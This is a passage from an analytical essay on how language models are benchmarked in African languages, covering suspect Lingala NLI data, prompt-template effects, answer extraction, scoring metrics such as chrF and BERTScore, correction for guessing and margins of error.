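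Lingala has little online text, and a weak model might well be at chance level. Llama 3.1 70B is close to it in several languages. But some of the models that failed on Lingala did well elsewhere, as a comparison with Oromo and with the other two languages translated through French shows:

| Test and model | Lingala | Oromo | Ewe | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriXNLI, GPT-4o | 32.7 | 71.2 | 45.0 | 52.7 |
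| AfriXNLI, AfroXLMR-76L | 33.3 | 69.3 | 58.3 | 51.8 |
| AfriXNLI in English translation, AfroXLMR-76L | 32.8 | 65.8 | 54.3 | 47.5 |
| AfriMMLU, GPT-4o | 61.0 | 61.0 | 33.6 | 37.8 |
| AfriMGSM, GPT-4o | 51.2 | 61.2 | 8.8 | 28.0 |

The most obvious explanations don't fit these results:

- **The models can't read Lingala.** GPT-4o got 61% on AfriMMLU in Lingala, where guessing gets 25%, and solved half of the maths problems, where guessing gets almost nothing. AfroXLMR-76L had Lingala in its training text.
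- **The prompt was bad.** Adelani and colleagues tried five prompts, and GPT-4o got between 30.5% and 33.5% with all of them. AfroXLMR-76L doesn't use a prompt.
- **Translation through French lost the meaning.** The Ewe and Wolof translators also worked from French, and the same encoder got well above chance in both.
- **The models need the questions in English.** Machine translation into English didn't help. The translation system can handle Lingala, because on the maths problems it raised Gemma 2 27B's score from 18.0% to 47.2%.

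The most likely remaining explanation is that the Lingala sentences and labels don't match, for example because some rows of the file were reordered. If labels were attached to the wrong pairs, even a perfect reader of Lingala would score about 33%. If the second sentence of each pair belonged to a different first sentence, most pairs would be unrelated, and a good model would answer "neutral" almost every time. Since a third of the labels are "neutral", this would also give 33.3%, which is what AfroXLMR-76L scored.

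This is an inference from the scores. Very poor translations could produce the same pattern, although they would have to lose nearly all of the meaning even after a coordinator's review. The low AfriCOMET scores for Lingala fit either explanation, but Twi and Wolof also had low scores without a similar collapse. A Lingala speaker could probably settle the matter by comparing a few dozen pairs with the English.

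There is no sign that AfriXNLI has been corrected. In 2026, its page on Hugging Face, where Adelani and colleagues publish the datasets, still listed its last update as 12 May 2024, before the IrokoBench paper came out. Ojo and colleagues' AfroBench collection on the same site links to this dataset.

Ogunade's 2026 audit found equal numbers of the three labels in every language of AfriXNLI, but some labels could still be attached to the wrong questions. Ogunade counted Lingala among 15 usable languages, and two of the study's three encoders beat chance in 14 of them. Ogunade doesn't name the exception, but it may be Lingala.

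If the data are faulty, the effect on overall averages is modest. GPT-4o averages 64.3% on AfriXNLI with Lingala and 66.4% without it. The effect on Lingala's own average is larger, because NLI is one of only seven tasks in AfroBench-Lite. If GPT-4o's real Lingala NLI accuracy were 60%, the faulty task would be lowering its Lingala average by about four points. Adelani and colleagues list Lingala among the five lowest-performing languages, yet GPT-4o's Lingala results on the other two tasks are about average for the African languages. Leaving Lingala out of AfriXNLI averages would be sensible until someone checks the file.

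### Corrections and audits

Errors in African-language test sets are not unusual. In 2024, researchers published corrections to FLORES in Hausa, Northern Sotho, Xitsonga and isiZulu after native speakers found inaccuracies and inconsistencies in all four translations. Hausa and isiZulu are also in AfroBench-Lite.

A correction to FLORES doesn't automatically reach the datasets built from it. SIB-200 and Belebele have their own copies of the text, and a suite that uses the original FLORES still has the old sentences. Two groups can therefore report a "FLORES score" for Hausa based on different reference translations.

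Test sets in high-resource languages also contain errors. Kranti, Bernier-Colborne and colleagues checked recent French and Telugu test sets by hand and found several (*Test Set Quality in Multilingual LLM Evaluation*). The African-language sets are probably no cleaner, since Lingala and Wolof have far fewer translators and reviewers than French.

Two studies from 2026 looked at AfriXNLI. Ogunade mainly examined whether the data overlap with XNLI and did not reread the translations. In *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation*, Tiwari, Ogunremu and colleagues (2026) ran two encoders on random samples of 50 to 500 pairs in 16 languages to find how many test questions a stable score requires. Scores varied a lot between samples of 50 to 100 pairs and settled at around 300, the minimum they recommend. The number needed also depended on the language. One model's score was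 stable at 200 pairs in Shona but still changing at 500 in Wolof.

Tiwari and colleagues also found that average accuracy fell as the samples grew in some languages, such as Yoruba, and concluded that small tests overstate accuracy. That is doubtful. A random sample is as likely to be too hard as too easy, so the average over many samples should be the same at any size. The average more likely fell because they drew few samples. They also suggest that ambiguous translations and uneven labels may explain some of the odd results, but they didn't check the translations, and Ogunade found the labels balanced.

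Their finding about variation is on firmer ground, and it matters for the smaller datasets. For a model that gets about 60% right, the margin of error from the choice of questions alone is roughly:

- 4 points either way on AfriXNLI's 600 pairs or AfriMMLU's 500 questions
- 6 points on AfriMGSM's 250 problems
- 10 points on a single AfriMMLU subject, with 100 questions

A five-point lead for one model in Yoruba maths could therefore be luck, although the comparison is a little more precise when both models answer the same questions.

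AfriMMLU and AfriMGSM don't seem to have had a comparable audit. Their files on Hugging Face changed in April and May 2025, after the IrokoBench paper's results, and the listing gives the dates but no description of the changes. Anyone comparing a new score with the published ones should check whether the questions are still the same.

*Afri-XNLI+* (2026) may eventually help by extending XNLI to more African languages with a mix of machine translation, human translation and validation. It keeps the original English labels, so a sentence pair whose meaning changed in translation would still have the wrong label unless a validator caught it.

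## How a model is made to answer

A model's score on a benchmark depends on how the tester presents the questions and what counts as an answer. For both fine-tuned encoders and prompted LLMs, a change in procedure can move the score by ten points or more even though the model's knowledge of the language stays the same.

### Training on English and testing elsewhere

The procedure that Hu and colleagues set for XTREME has four steps:

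1. Take a pretrained encoder. Any amount and kind of pretraining text is allowed, but researchers should disclose it, especially if it includes translated sentence pairs.
2. Fine-tune the encoder on English examples of one task. The number of examples runs from 3,696 for TyDi QA to 392,702 for NLI. Researchers should add no other labelled data for that task.
3. Adjust training settings using English validation data only.
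4. Test the fine-tuned encoder, unchanged, in every language that the task covers. Then start again from the pretrained encoder for the next task.

In the third step, nobody adjusts the model after seeing how it did in Swahili, so its score is a fair estimate of how well it would work in a language with no labelled examples.

A low score can still mean either that the encoder learned little Swahili in pretraining or that it knows the language but lacks examples of the task in it. To help tell these apart, Hu and colleagues also trained mBERT in other ways. For translate-train, they machine-translated the English training examples into the target language and trained on the result. For in-language training, they used real labelled data in the target language, either all of it or only 1,000 examples.

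| mBERT's training data | Part-of-speech tagging | Name-finding | TyDi QA | XQuAD | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only (XTREME's standard) | 71.5 | 62.2 | 59.7 | 64.5 | 65.4 |
| English, machine-translated into the target language | – | – | 55.1 | 70.0 | 74.6 |
| The same, with all languages trained together | – | – | 64.2 | 72.4 | 75.1 |
| 1,000 in-language examples | 87.6 | 77.9 | 58.7 | – | – |
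| All in-language examples | 89.8 | 88.3 | 74.5 | – | – |
| The same, with all languages trained together | 91.5 | 89.1 | 77.6 | – | – |

The encoder's pretraining is the same in every row. In part-of-speech tagging, training on 1,000 examples in the target language scored 16 points higher than training on 21,253 in English. Much of the apparently weak knowledge of the target languages was a lack of training examples. This matters for Yoruba because XTREME tests it only on word tagging, where English-only training fell furthest behind in-language training.

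Hu and colleagues conclude that 1,000 examples are about as good as the full data for word tagging. That holds for part-of-speech tagging, but the full data added another ten points in named entity recognition. They also conclude that training on English beats training on 1,000 in-language examples for question answering. The two were closer to a tie for mBERT on TyDi QA, where English training scored one point higher on F1 but 2.6 points lower on exact match.

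Translate-train raised four of the five scores that Hu and colleagues report for it. The exception was TyDi QA, which fell when they trained one language at a time. It has few English questions to translate, and in question answering someone also has to find where the answer ended up in the translated passage. The method needs a good translation system, so it is least useful where labelled data is scarcest. (Hu and colleagues also tried the reverse, translating the test questions into English.)

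### Prompts in IrokoBench and AfroBench

Ojo and colleagues write the instruction in each prompt in English and insert the test item in the African language. In a topic question, for example, the model reads a list of English categories, such as travel, politics and sports, then a Yoruba sentence, and must reply with one of the English words. They chose this format because earlier work found that LLMs follow English instructions better.

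Most AfroBench tasks test one skill, understanding an African-language text. A Yoruba speaker using a chatbot would probably write the whole message in Yoruba and want a Yoruba reply, which these tasks don't test. Other tasks, such as translation into an African language, do require the model to write in that language.

IrokoBench and AfroBench have five prompt templates for each task, which are fixed wordings with gaps for the test item. The exception is text generation in AfroBench, which has three because these tasks are slow and expensive to run. The IrokoBench templates for NLI differ in length, in whether they name the language, and in the labels they ask for. The shortest gives the first sentence, then "Question:" and the second sentence, followed by "True, False, or Neither?" Another tells the model that it is an expert in NLI in the language being tested.

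Some templates look careless. The NLI template and the AfroBench film-review template that worked best for GPT-4o both describe the input text as being "in English". Either the papers print the English version of each prompt, or GPT-4o got its best results from prompts that named the wrong language.

### Reading the answer

Suppose the model has to choose between A, B, C and D. There are two ways to find out which it chose.

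In the first method, the tester puts each answer option after the prompt in turn and sees which one the model gives the highest probability. This works because a language model assigns a probability to any continuation of a text. Adelani and colleagues used this method for open models on NLI and AfriMMLU with the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used open-source testing program from the research group EleutherAI. According to its documentation, the program's multiple-choice setting computes the logarithm of each option's probability (*Concepts & Architecture* page) and then ranks the options (*task configuration* page). Ranking by logarithms gives the same order as ranking by the probabilities themselves.

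The second way is to let the model write a reply and search the text for an answer. Adelani and colleagues had to do this for proprietary models, whose providers didn't release the probabilities. They wrote a verbalizer, a set of rules that matches words in the reply to the allowed answers. Ojo and colleagues say that, for each task, they used the same method with open and proprietary models. But GPT-4o's multiple-choice answers probably came from its written replies too, because its probabilities weren't available.

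Using the model's most probable label as its answer prevents unreadable answers, but a model can favour one label whatever the question. The open model mT0 scored 51.0% on AfriXNLI with its best template. With another template it scored 33.4%, and only 34.0% in English, about what it would get by always choosing the same label.

When a benchmark scores written replies, a model that can answer correctly may still be marked wrong. One AfriMMLU template begins by telling the model to analyse each question critically. With this template, GPT-4o mini's English score fell from 82.6% to 39.4%, and its African average fell from 45.5% to 27.5%, just above guessing. The score of Gemma 2 27B, which was based on probabilities, hardly changed. GPT-4o mini may have written an analysis from which the verbalizer failed to extract the answer letter. Or the prompt may have left out the question, since the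 template in the paper's appendix has no line for it, though a version in a footnote does. In either case, the low African score has little to do with African languages.

An even clearer case is in AfroBench-Lite, where Meta's Llama 4 Maverick solved 97.6% of the English maths problems but scored 11.2% on the English multiple-choice knowledge test, well below the 25% expected from random guessing. A model is unlikely to score that low through ignorance alone. The scoring most likely failed to read its replies, and if so, the model's 15.8% for African languages on the same test is not a valid measure of its knowledge either.

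### Working through maths problems

The maths questions in AfriMGSM have no answer options, so every model writes its answer. Adelani and colleagues say they used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before the final number, but none of the five templates in the paper includes an instruction to do this. One calls for "direct numerical answers" and another for the number "without any supplementary information". The worked examples in the few-shot prompts were meant to elicit chain-of-thought, but without examples a model showed its working only if it did so by default.

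This may explain an odd result for Gemini 1.5 Pro. With the template that forbids supplementary information, it averaged 27.6% in the African languages (including Vai), against 52.3% with its best template. In English, the scores were 53.6% and 82.8%. Perhaps Gemini followed the instruction literally and left out its working. But the same wording gave GPT-4o and Gemma 2 27B their best English scores.

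### Reporting each model's best prompt

Both African suites publish the score from each model's best template. Ojo and colleagues explain that this avoids putting a model at a disadvantage because it is sensitive to wording. The results of GPT-4o and Aya-101, an open multilingual model, on AfriXNLI show how much the wording can matter:

| Template | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, African average | GPT-4o, gap to English | Aya-101, African average |
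|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: entailment, contradiction or neutral? | 68.5 | 55.3 | 13.2 | 47.7 |
| 2: True, False, or Neither? | 74.3 | 49.6 | 24.7 | 49.9 |
| 3: detailed task description | 89.2 | 64.3 | 24.9 | 45.7 |
| 4: expert in the named language | 76.0 | 62.9 | 13.1 | 51.5 |
| 5: true, false or inconclusive? | 79.8 | 59.7 | 20.1 | 46.7 |

The two models are level with template 2, but GPT-4o is almost 19 points ahead with template 3. The gap between GPT-4o's scores in English and in African languages is also nearly twice as large with template 3 as with template 4, because its English score is much higher with template 3 while its African-language score barely changes.

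The effect is smaller across AfroBench as a whole. Ojo and colleagues also publish averages over all templates for every task except summarisation. On the columns that appear in both sets of results, GPT-4o drops from 59.2 with its best prompts to 55.6 on average, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 57.9 to 54.4, and the smaller Gemma 2 9B from 41.3 to 36.9. Reporting the best prompts adds about four points and leaves these three models in the same order.

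Scores on some individual tasks vary much more with the prompt. GPT-4o scored 63.5 on hate speech with its best prompt and 49.5 on average. On questions about passages in another language, its best and average scores were 43.4 and 31.6 respectively. Translation scores hardly changed for any model. GPT-4o's average in reading comprehension (71.4) is higher than its reported best (69.2), which is impossible on the same data, so the two figures must cover different test sets.

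IrokoBench and AfroBench both appear to have chosen the best template from test scores, though AfriXNLI has 450 development pairs per language that they could have used instead. Neither has an equivalent of XTREME's rule against adjusting a model on target-language results. The best-prompt score is closer to what a developer could achieve after careful testing, while the average is closer to what a user gets from whatever wording comes to mind.

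The method is also fair only if every model is tested with the same number of templates. Adelani and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Opus with only one template because the model was expensive to run. On AfriXNLI it scored 58.1%, well behind GPT-4o's 64.3%. With the same template, GPT-4o scored 55.3% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 57.9%, both slightly below Claude Opus.

AfroBench-Lite seems to choose a separate prompt template for English, while IrokoBench scores each model in English with the template that worked best for African languages. GPT-4o gets 84.0% on English maths in IrokoBench. AfroBench-Lite reports 88.8%, which matches IrokoBench's result for a different template, but its average for African languages matches the template that IrokoBench used. The gaps between English and African languages in maths therefore aren't directly comparable across the two benchmarks.

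*AfrIFact* (2026), a set of fact-checking tests for African languages, instead reports the average of three prompts for open models, which avoids rewarding a lucky wording. But it uses only one prompt for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to save money, so a comparison between GPT-5.2 and the open models still depends partly on the choice of that prompt.

### Adding worked examples

Averaged over AfroBench's tasks, the effect of a few-shot prompt depended on the model:

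| Model | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.1 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56.2 | 49.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46.8 | 45.2 |

GPT-4o gained most from examples where the instruction alone left the task unclear. Accent restoration improved by 7.8 points, and by 16.4 in Ghomálá', since the prompt doesn't specify where the accents go. Hate-speech detection gained 5.8 points. The task is to distinguish abuse from hate, which targets a group, and even native speakers find this hard. Ojo and colleagues cite a Yoruba tweet insulting Igbo people as a whole, which Gemini labelled abuse without examples and hate with five.

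Gemini's overall drop looks like a formatting problem. Its reading-comprehension score fell from 53.0 to 24.4 and its NLI score from 62.0 to 35.9, both close to chance. Its scores also fell sharply in part-of-speech tagging, multiple-choice knowledge and cross-lingual question answering. Five examples are unlikely to have made the model worse at reading. Over the other ten columns, Gemini rose from 56.7 to 58.0, a gain much like GPT-4o's. That comparison excludes columns because their scores fell, so it is only suggestive, but the overall score of 49.9 is not good evidence that examples harm Gemini.

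When given examples, Gemma 2 27B gained 13 points on NLI and more than 20 on intent detection, but its score on named entity recognition fell from 50.8 to 14.5. In IrokoBench, examples helped Gemma and Llama 3.1 70B on NLI and AfriMMLU but not on maths, while GPT-4o improved only on maths, by 6.3 points. Examples may have helped the open models with the form of the answer but not with doing maths in African languages.

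Later models also differ in how much examples in the prompt help them. *Ibom NLP* (2025), which covers minority languages of Nigeria including Ibibio, found that examples improved Google's Gemini models but did little for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. The paper suggests that Gemini may be more multilingual. Given the Gemini 1.5 results in AfroBench, it seems just as possible that the models handle long prompts differently.

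### Small fine-tuned models against LLMs

A small encoder could still match the best LLMs of 2024 on some African-language tasks. On AfriXNLI, AfroXLMR-76L averaged 65.7% against GPT-4o's 64.3%. The encoder has 559 million parameters and, as in XTREME, was trained on labelled NLI examples only in English.

That lead is weaker than it looks, because without the Lingala data, which appear faulty, GPT-4o was ahead in eight languages and the encoder in seven. Most of the encoder's advantage came from Ewe, where it scored 58.3% and GPT-4o 45.0%, and from Amharic. However, GPT-4o's score comes from the best of five templates, and with an average template it scored 58.4%.

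The choice of encoder also affects the comparison. XLM-R, which was trained on only five of the African languages in the test, scored about 16 points below AfroXLMR-76L, and GPT-4o beat every encoder except AfroXLMR-76L. AfroBench's NLI baseline is an older version of AfroXLMR that scored 61.4%, so GPT-4o beats the encoder baseline in AfroBench but loses to AfroXLMR-76L in IrokoBench.

AfroBench makes the comparison on every task with training data. Its fine-tuned models averaged 70.4, against 58.9 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 58.1 for GPT-4o. Averaging the task scores in the paper directly gives about 57 for both LLMs, so the real gap may be a little larger. It is very uneven:

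| Task | Fine-tuned model | Best LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Name-finding | 84.6 | 50.8 (Gemma 2 27B) |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 89.4 | 62.8 (GPT-4o) |
| Accent restoration | 79.4 | 55.6 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| Recognising what a user wants | 93.7 | 74.3 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| Hate speech | 77.2 | 63.5 (GPT-4o) |
| Sentiment | 72.1 | 68.3 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| Topic classification | 74.4 | 76.7 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
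| NLI | 61.4 | 64.3 (GPT-4o) |
| Cross-lingual question answering | 52.5 | 62.5 (Aya-101) |

The fine-tuned models lead the LLMs most on tasks with their own conventions. To find names, for example, a model has to know what the annotators counted as an organisation, and an LLM must also return the names in an unusual format, separated by dollar signs. Aya-101 scored zero on both word-tagging tasks but did well on topic classification, so it evidently failed to produce the required format. The LLMs had already matched the fine-tuned models on topic classification and NLI, where the answer is a single label. Much of the 12-point average gap therefore reflects familiarity with the task and its format, and is weak evidence that the fine-tuned encoders understand African languages better.

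These results are for models from 2024. Ojo and colleagues later added GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both released in 2025, to AfroBench-Lite. On its NLI task, GPT-4.1 scored 67.5% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 66.5%, about the same as AfroXLMR-76L (66.7%) and GPT-4o (66.3%) over the same 14 languages. On recognising what a user wants, GPT-4.1 scored 84.4%, closer to the fine-tuned model's 93.7% than GPT-4o had been, though AfroBench-Lite uses two fewer languages for this task.

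Fine-tuning still helped with smaller languages in late 2025. In *Ibom NLP*, a fine-tuned encoder from the same family, AfroXLMR-61L, did better overall than LLMs prompted without examples. But Gemini 2.5 Flash was competitive with models fine-tuned on more than 700 examples. For a group that has no labelled data, prompting a current LLM may now be the better starting point, and labelling a few hundred sentences is still an inexpensive way to check how well it works.

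Researchers now fine-tune LLMs as well as prompting them. *AfrIFact* tests AfriqueQwen-14B, one of the AfriqueLLM models, both with prompts and after fine-tuning on the fact-checking task. This shows how much the training data helps a single model.

### The reasoning setting

Many models released since late 2024 can write out long reasoning before they reply, and developers often let users turn this on or off or limit its length. Anyone running a benchmark now needs to record this setting along with the prompt.

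*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) tested the effect of reasoning by running Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on and off, keeping the model otherwise the same. For one task, generating the next turn in a conversation, the "on" setting initially let the amount of reasoning vary, and in trial runs the model didn't reason at all. The researchers had to switch to a fixed reasoning budget, because otherwise both conditions would have run without reasoning.

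African American English is a variety of English, so the study's results don't carry over to Yoruba or Wolof, but its design would. The African-language evaluations described here compare different models, such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which differ in more than reasoning. Until someone tests one model on AfriMGSM at several reasoning levels, it is hard to tell how much of a newer model's gain in African-language maths comes from better language ability and how much from longer reasoning.

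## How answers become scores and averages

Once a model has answered, a program compares each answer with the key and turns the results into a score. The three suites mostly use five metrics:

| Metric | XTREME | IrokoBench | AfroBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | NLI, paraphrase detection, one sentence-matching task | NLI, AfriMMLU | Multiple-choice questions, intent detection, part-of-speech tagging |
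| Exact match | Question answering, next to F1 | Maths | Maths |
| F1 | Question answering, word tagging, the other sentence-matching task | – | Name-finding, sentiment |
| chrF | – | – | Translation, accent restoration |
| BERTScore | – | – | Summaries |

Different suites can use different metrics for the same task. XTREME reports part-of-speech tagging as F1 and AfroBench reports it as accuracy, so their Yoruba tagging scores aren't on the same scale.

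### Accuracy, exact match and F1

Accuracy is the share of questions the model got right. It works well when every label is equally common, as in AfriXNLI, but it misleads when one label dominates. If 90 out of 100 tweets were neutral, a program that always answered "neutral" would have 90% accuracy.

Exact match applies the same idea to answers that the model writes or marks in a passage. An answer counts only if it is identical to the key. This suits maths problems, where the answer is a number such as 25, but it can be too strict for answers in words. If the key is "July 1960" and the model marks "in July 1960", the answer scores zero.

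F1 gives partial credit. It combines precision, the share of the model's answer that is in the key, with recall, the share of the key that is in the model's answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the correct answer is "July 1960", the answer "in July 1960" has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.8. For name-finding, the scoring program counts whole names instead of words. For sentiment, it calculates F1 separately for each label, so a model that always answers "neutral" gets zero for both the positive and negative labels.

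Exact match and F1 treat each word in a text answer as either right or wrong, which is a problem in languages that pack much of a sentence into one word. *Beyond N-Grams* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025) gives the example of the Shona word *vakaenda*, "they went", which consists of *va* (they), *ka* (remote past), *end* (go) and a final vowel. A model that wrote *vaenda* would omit only the tense marker but get the same score as for an unrelated word. In English, F1 would give "they go" credit for "they".

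Tone marks raise the same problem. In Fongbe, a language of Benin that AfroBench lists as Fon, three words that differ only in their marks mean "harvest", "build" and "neck". A word-matching metric gives zero to a word with the wrong mark, whether the mark makes it a different word or is a slip that any reader would correct from context.

These difficulties matter for translations and summaries. The IrokoBench tasks mostly avoid them, because the model only has to produce a label, a letter or a number.

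### chrF

chrF compares short runs of characters instead of whole words. It takes every run of one to six characters in the model's translation and in a human reference translation, works out precision and recall, and combines them with more weight on recall:

chrF = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

If we count only pairs of adjacent letters, *vaenda* has five, and all five are among the seven in *vakaenda*. Precision is 100%, recall is 71%, and the score is 76% instead of zero. AfroBench uses a variant, chrF++, which also counts matching words.

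*Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) rejects BLEU, an older metric that matches sequences of whole words, because BLEU scores were especially low relative to chrF in languages that build long words, including Luganda and Lingala.

chrF measures how closely a translation's text matches a reference translation, so a score of 35 doesn't mean that 35% of the translation is correct. Even an excellent translator wouldn't get close to 100, because many good translations use different words from the reference. In AfroBench-Lite's English results, no model scores above about 73 on translation.

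chrF is also a blunt instrument for tone, since a wrong tone mark is just another wrong character. *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages* (2026) found the same weakness in the character error rate, a measure for speech recognition. In one sentence of Uneme, a Nigerian language, the system got 32.5% of characters wrong. A finer measure showed that it got 21% of the tones wrong but only about 6% of the sound features overall. The character error rate alone couldn't have shown that tone was the main trouble.

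This matters most for AfriADR, where the whole task is to restore accents. One of its Wolof sentences is *Ñaari taggatkat lañu yu xarañ lu kawe*, which the model receives with plain n's in place of the three ñ's. If the model copied the sentence back unchanged, its chrF would be about 72, because most of the characters were already right.

Copying the input unchanged would score lower in languages with more accent marks, such as Yoruba and Ghomálá', but still well above zero. This may explain why Gemma 1.1 7B, one of the weakest models in AfroBench, scored nearly as high on accent restoration (50.8) as GPT-4o (54.9). Without a published score for copying the input, it is hard to tell how much either model restored.

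### BERTScore

BERTScore is meant to measure how close a summary is in meaning to the reference, even when the wording differs. An encoder turns each token of the two texts into a vector. Each token in the model's summary is then matched to the most similar token in the reference by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Precision is the average similarity of these matches. Recall is the same average when each reference token is matched to the summary, and F1 combines the two.

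This works only if the encoder gives different vectors to texts with different meanings. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) checked this with XLM-R, whose training text included Hausa but not Fongbe. Texts within one language should typically have a similarity of 0.5 to 0.7. In both Hausa and Fongbe it was above 0.99, so XLM-R gave almost all texts very similar vectors.

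Native and fluent speakers rated the LLMs' Hausa translations between 4.0 and 4.5 out of 5, and the Fongbe ones between 1.0 and 2.2. Claude Sonnet 4's BERTScore was 0.878 in Hausa and 0.884 in Fongbe, so the poor translations scored slightly higher than the good ones. Its chrF++ was 40.4 in Hausa and 15.6 in Fongbe. Some of the Fongbe reference translations were bad, including one in romanised Chinese. Bad references would lower chrF++ but don't affect the speakers' ratings.

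AfroBench's summarization scores are also close together. GPT-4o got 66.5 and Llama 3 8B got 66.2, although GPT-4o's score for translating into African languages was more than twice Llama's. Some weak models scored in the 40s, so the metric probably detects gross failures, but it doesn't seem able to rank models that write plausible summaries.

*Evaluating the Efficacy of Summarization Evaluation across Languages* (2021) found BERTScore the best metric for most of the languages it covered. But Mondshine and colleagues point out that this study included no languages like Arabic and Hebrew, which fuse several meanings into each word. COMET, a model trained on human judgements of translations, did better than other encoder-based metrics in their own comparison with human ratings in eight languages, including Yoruba.

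COMET has gaps in language coverage. Adjovi and colleagues found that it ranked Qwen2.5-7B first in Fongbe, although the model's chrF++ was by far the lowest. *AfriScience-MT* (2026) reports chrF alongside SSA-COMET, a version of COMET trained on human ratings for 14 African language pairs. If SSA-COMET is high and chrF very low, the model may have written fluent text that isn't a translation of the source. Ojo and colleagues chose chrF++ for translation, which they call a compromise, because the encoder-based metrics don't cover many of AfroBench's languages.

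### Correcting for guessing

Guessing gets about 25% on AfriMMLU, so part of any score may be luck. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, and *g* is the chance level. Its expected score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, which rearranges to:

*k* = (*s* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

GPT-4o scored 33.6% on AfriMMLU in Ewe and 87.4% in English. Corrected for guessing, these scores become about 11% and 83%. The English score is 2.6 times the Ewe score before the correction and about seven times after it.

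Most of that 11% seems to come from elementary mathematics. In a breakdown by Adelani and colleagues, with slightly different totals, GPT-4o scored 55% on that subject in Ewe, but 25% in geography and 26% in microeconomics, about what guessing would give.

The correction also changes which IrokoBench task looks hardest for GPT-4o. The chance level is 33.3% for NLI and close to zero for maths, so the correction does not change the maths scores.

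| GPT-4o | NLI | AfriMMLU | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, published | 89.2 | 87.4 | 84.0 |
| African average, published | 64.3 | 60.0 | 52.6 |
| Gap in points, published | 24.9 | 27.4 | 31.4 |
| English, corrected | 83.8 | 83.2 | 84.0 |
| African average, corrected | 46.5 | 46.7 | 52.6 |
| Gap in points, corrected | 37.3 | 36.5 | 31.4 |

Adelani and colleagues call maths the most challenging task, followed by AfriMMLU and NLI, which matches the published scores. After the correction, maths has the highest average in African languages for both GPT-4o and Gemma 2 27B, and it is the task with GPT-4o's smallest gap to English. Leaving out the suspect Lingala NLI data raises GPT-4o's corrected NLI average only to about 50%.

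The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea. But a model may rule out two options and guess between the other two. It would then get about half of those questions right, and the formula would imply that it knew a third of them. The corrected scores are therefore more useful for comparing tasks with different chance levels than for measuring how much a model knows.

### Sampling error

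A test set is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked, and another sample would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for the 95% margin of error on a test of *n* right-or-wrong questions:

margin = 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*)

This is the source of the margins mentioned earlier, about 4 points either way for GPT-4o's 60% on AfriMMLU and about 6 for its 53% on AfriMGSM. Correcting for guessing also widens the margin, so GPT-4o's corrected 11% in Ewe could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 17%.

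When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends comparing them question by question. Both tend to fail on the hard questions, and this shared variation cancels out in the comparison. For two models that each get about half of 250 problems right, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 9 points without pairing. If the models' results have a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces it to about 6. This calculation requires each model's result on every question, which a table of totals doesn't contain.

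The formula doesn't apply to chrF, which is not an average of right and wrong answers. *AFRIDOC-MT* (2025), a set of translated documents in African languages, uses the bootstrap instead. The bootstrap draws a new test set at random from the original, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score. It does this 1,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

**Averages over languages.** GPT-4o's African average on AfriMMLU comes from 16 languages with 500 questions each, or 8,000 answers. Putting 8,000 into the formula gives a margin of only 1 point. This is too small because the languages share the same 500 questions in translation, and a question that is hard in Zulu is probably hard in Shona too.

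Miller measured this effect on MGSM, the maths benchmark AfriMGSM is based on, which has 250 problems, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 answers as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points. Grouping the translations of each problem together gave 1.62 points, almost twice as much. If AfriMMLU's questions are correlated to the same degree, the margin of error on GPT-4o's 16-language average is about 2.5 points. If every question were equally hard in every language, the margin would be 4 points, the same as for a single language.

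Even 2.5 points accounts only for the choice of questions. The choice of languages matters more if the average is supposed to describe African languages in general. In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) measured the two effects separately, using four small open LLMs on XQuAD, the translated question-answering set in XTREME. A model's scores typically varied by 5 to 12 points from one language to another. Within a language, changing the questions and rerunning the model typically moved the score by only 0.7 to 1.5 points.

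GPT-4o's AfriMMLU scores have a standard deviation of about 12 points across the 16 languages, which would give the average a margin of error of about 6 points if the languages were a random sample of African languages. But Adelani and colleagues picked widely spoken languages for which they could find translators, so GPT-4o's average over all African languages would probably be lower. Its mean over the 16 languages is 60.0, below the median of 62.7, because low scores in Ewe, Wolof and Twi pull it down.

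Ojo and colleagues publish 95% confidence intervals for AfroBench, calculated from the spread of scores over three or five prompts. GPT-4o's average on cross-lingual question answering is 31.6 ± 25.0, so its score varied widely with the wording of the prompt. The intervals don't measure how much a score would change with different questions, so a test with a narrow interval can still be small and noisy.

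### Averages over tasks

AfroBench's overall score for GPT-4o is 59.6, the plain mean of 16 columns. Each of the 15 tasks has one column, except translation, which has one for each direction and so counts twice. XTREME's overall score is calculated similarly. Its published averages fit a calculation that takes the mean of F1 and exact match for each question-answering task, then averages the nine tasks.

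Both averages combine scores that mean different things. In AfroBench, a score of 60 can mean 60% of answers correct, a fairly strong translation or an ordinary summary. The languages also vary by column. If a model does well in Swahili and badly in Umbundu, its Swahili raises its science score, but its Umbundu lowers only its translation and topic classification scores.

A task also has more influence on the ranking if its scores are more spread out, regardless of its importance. GPT-4o leads Gemma 2 27B by 11.9 points overall, and two of the 16 columns, intent detection and the science questions, account for 37% of that lead. Summarization adds almost nothing to it, because both models have a BERTScore of about 66.

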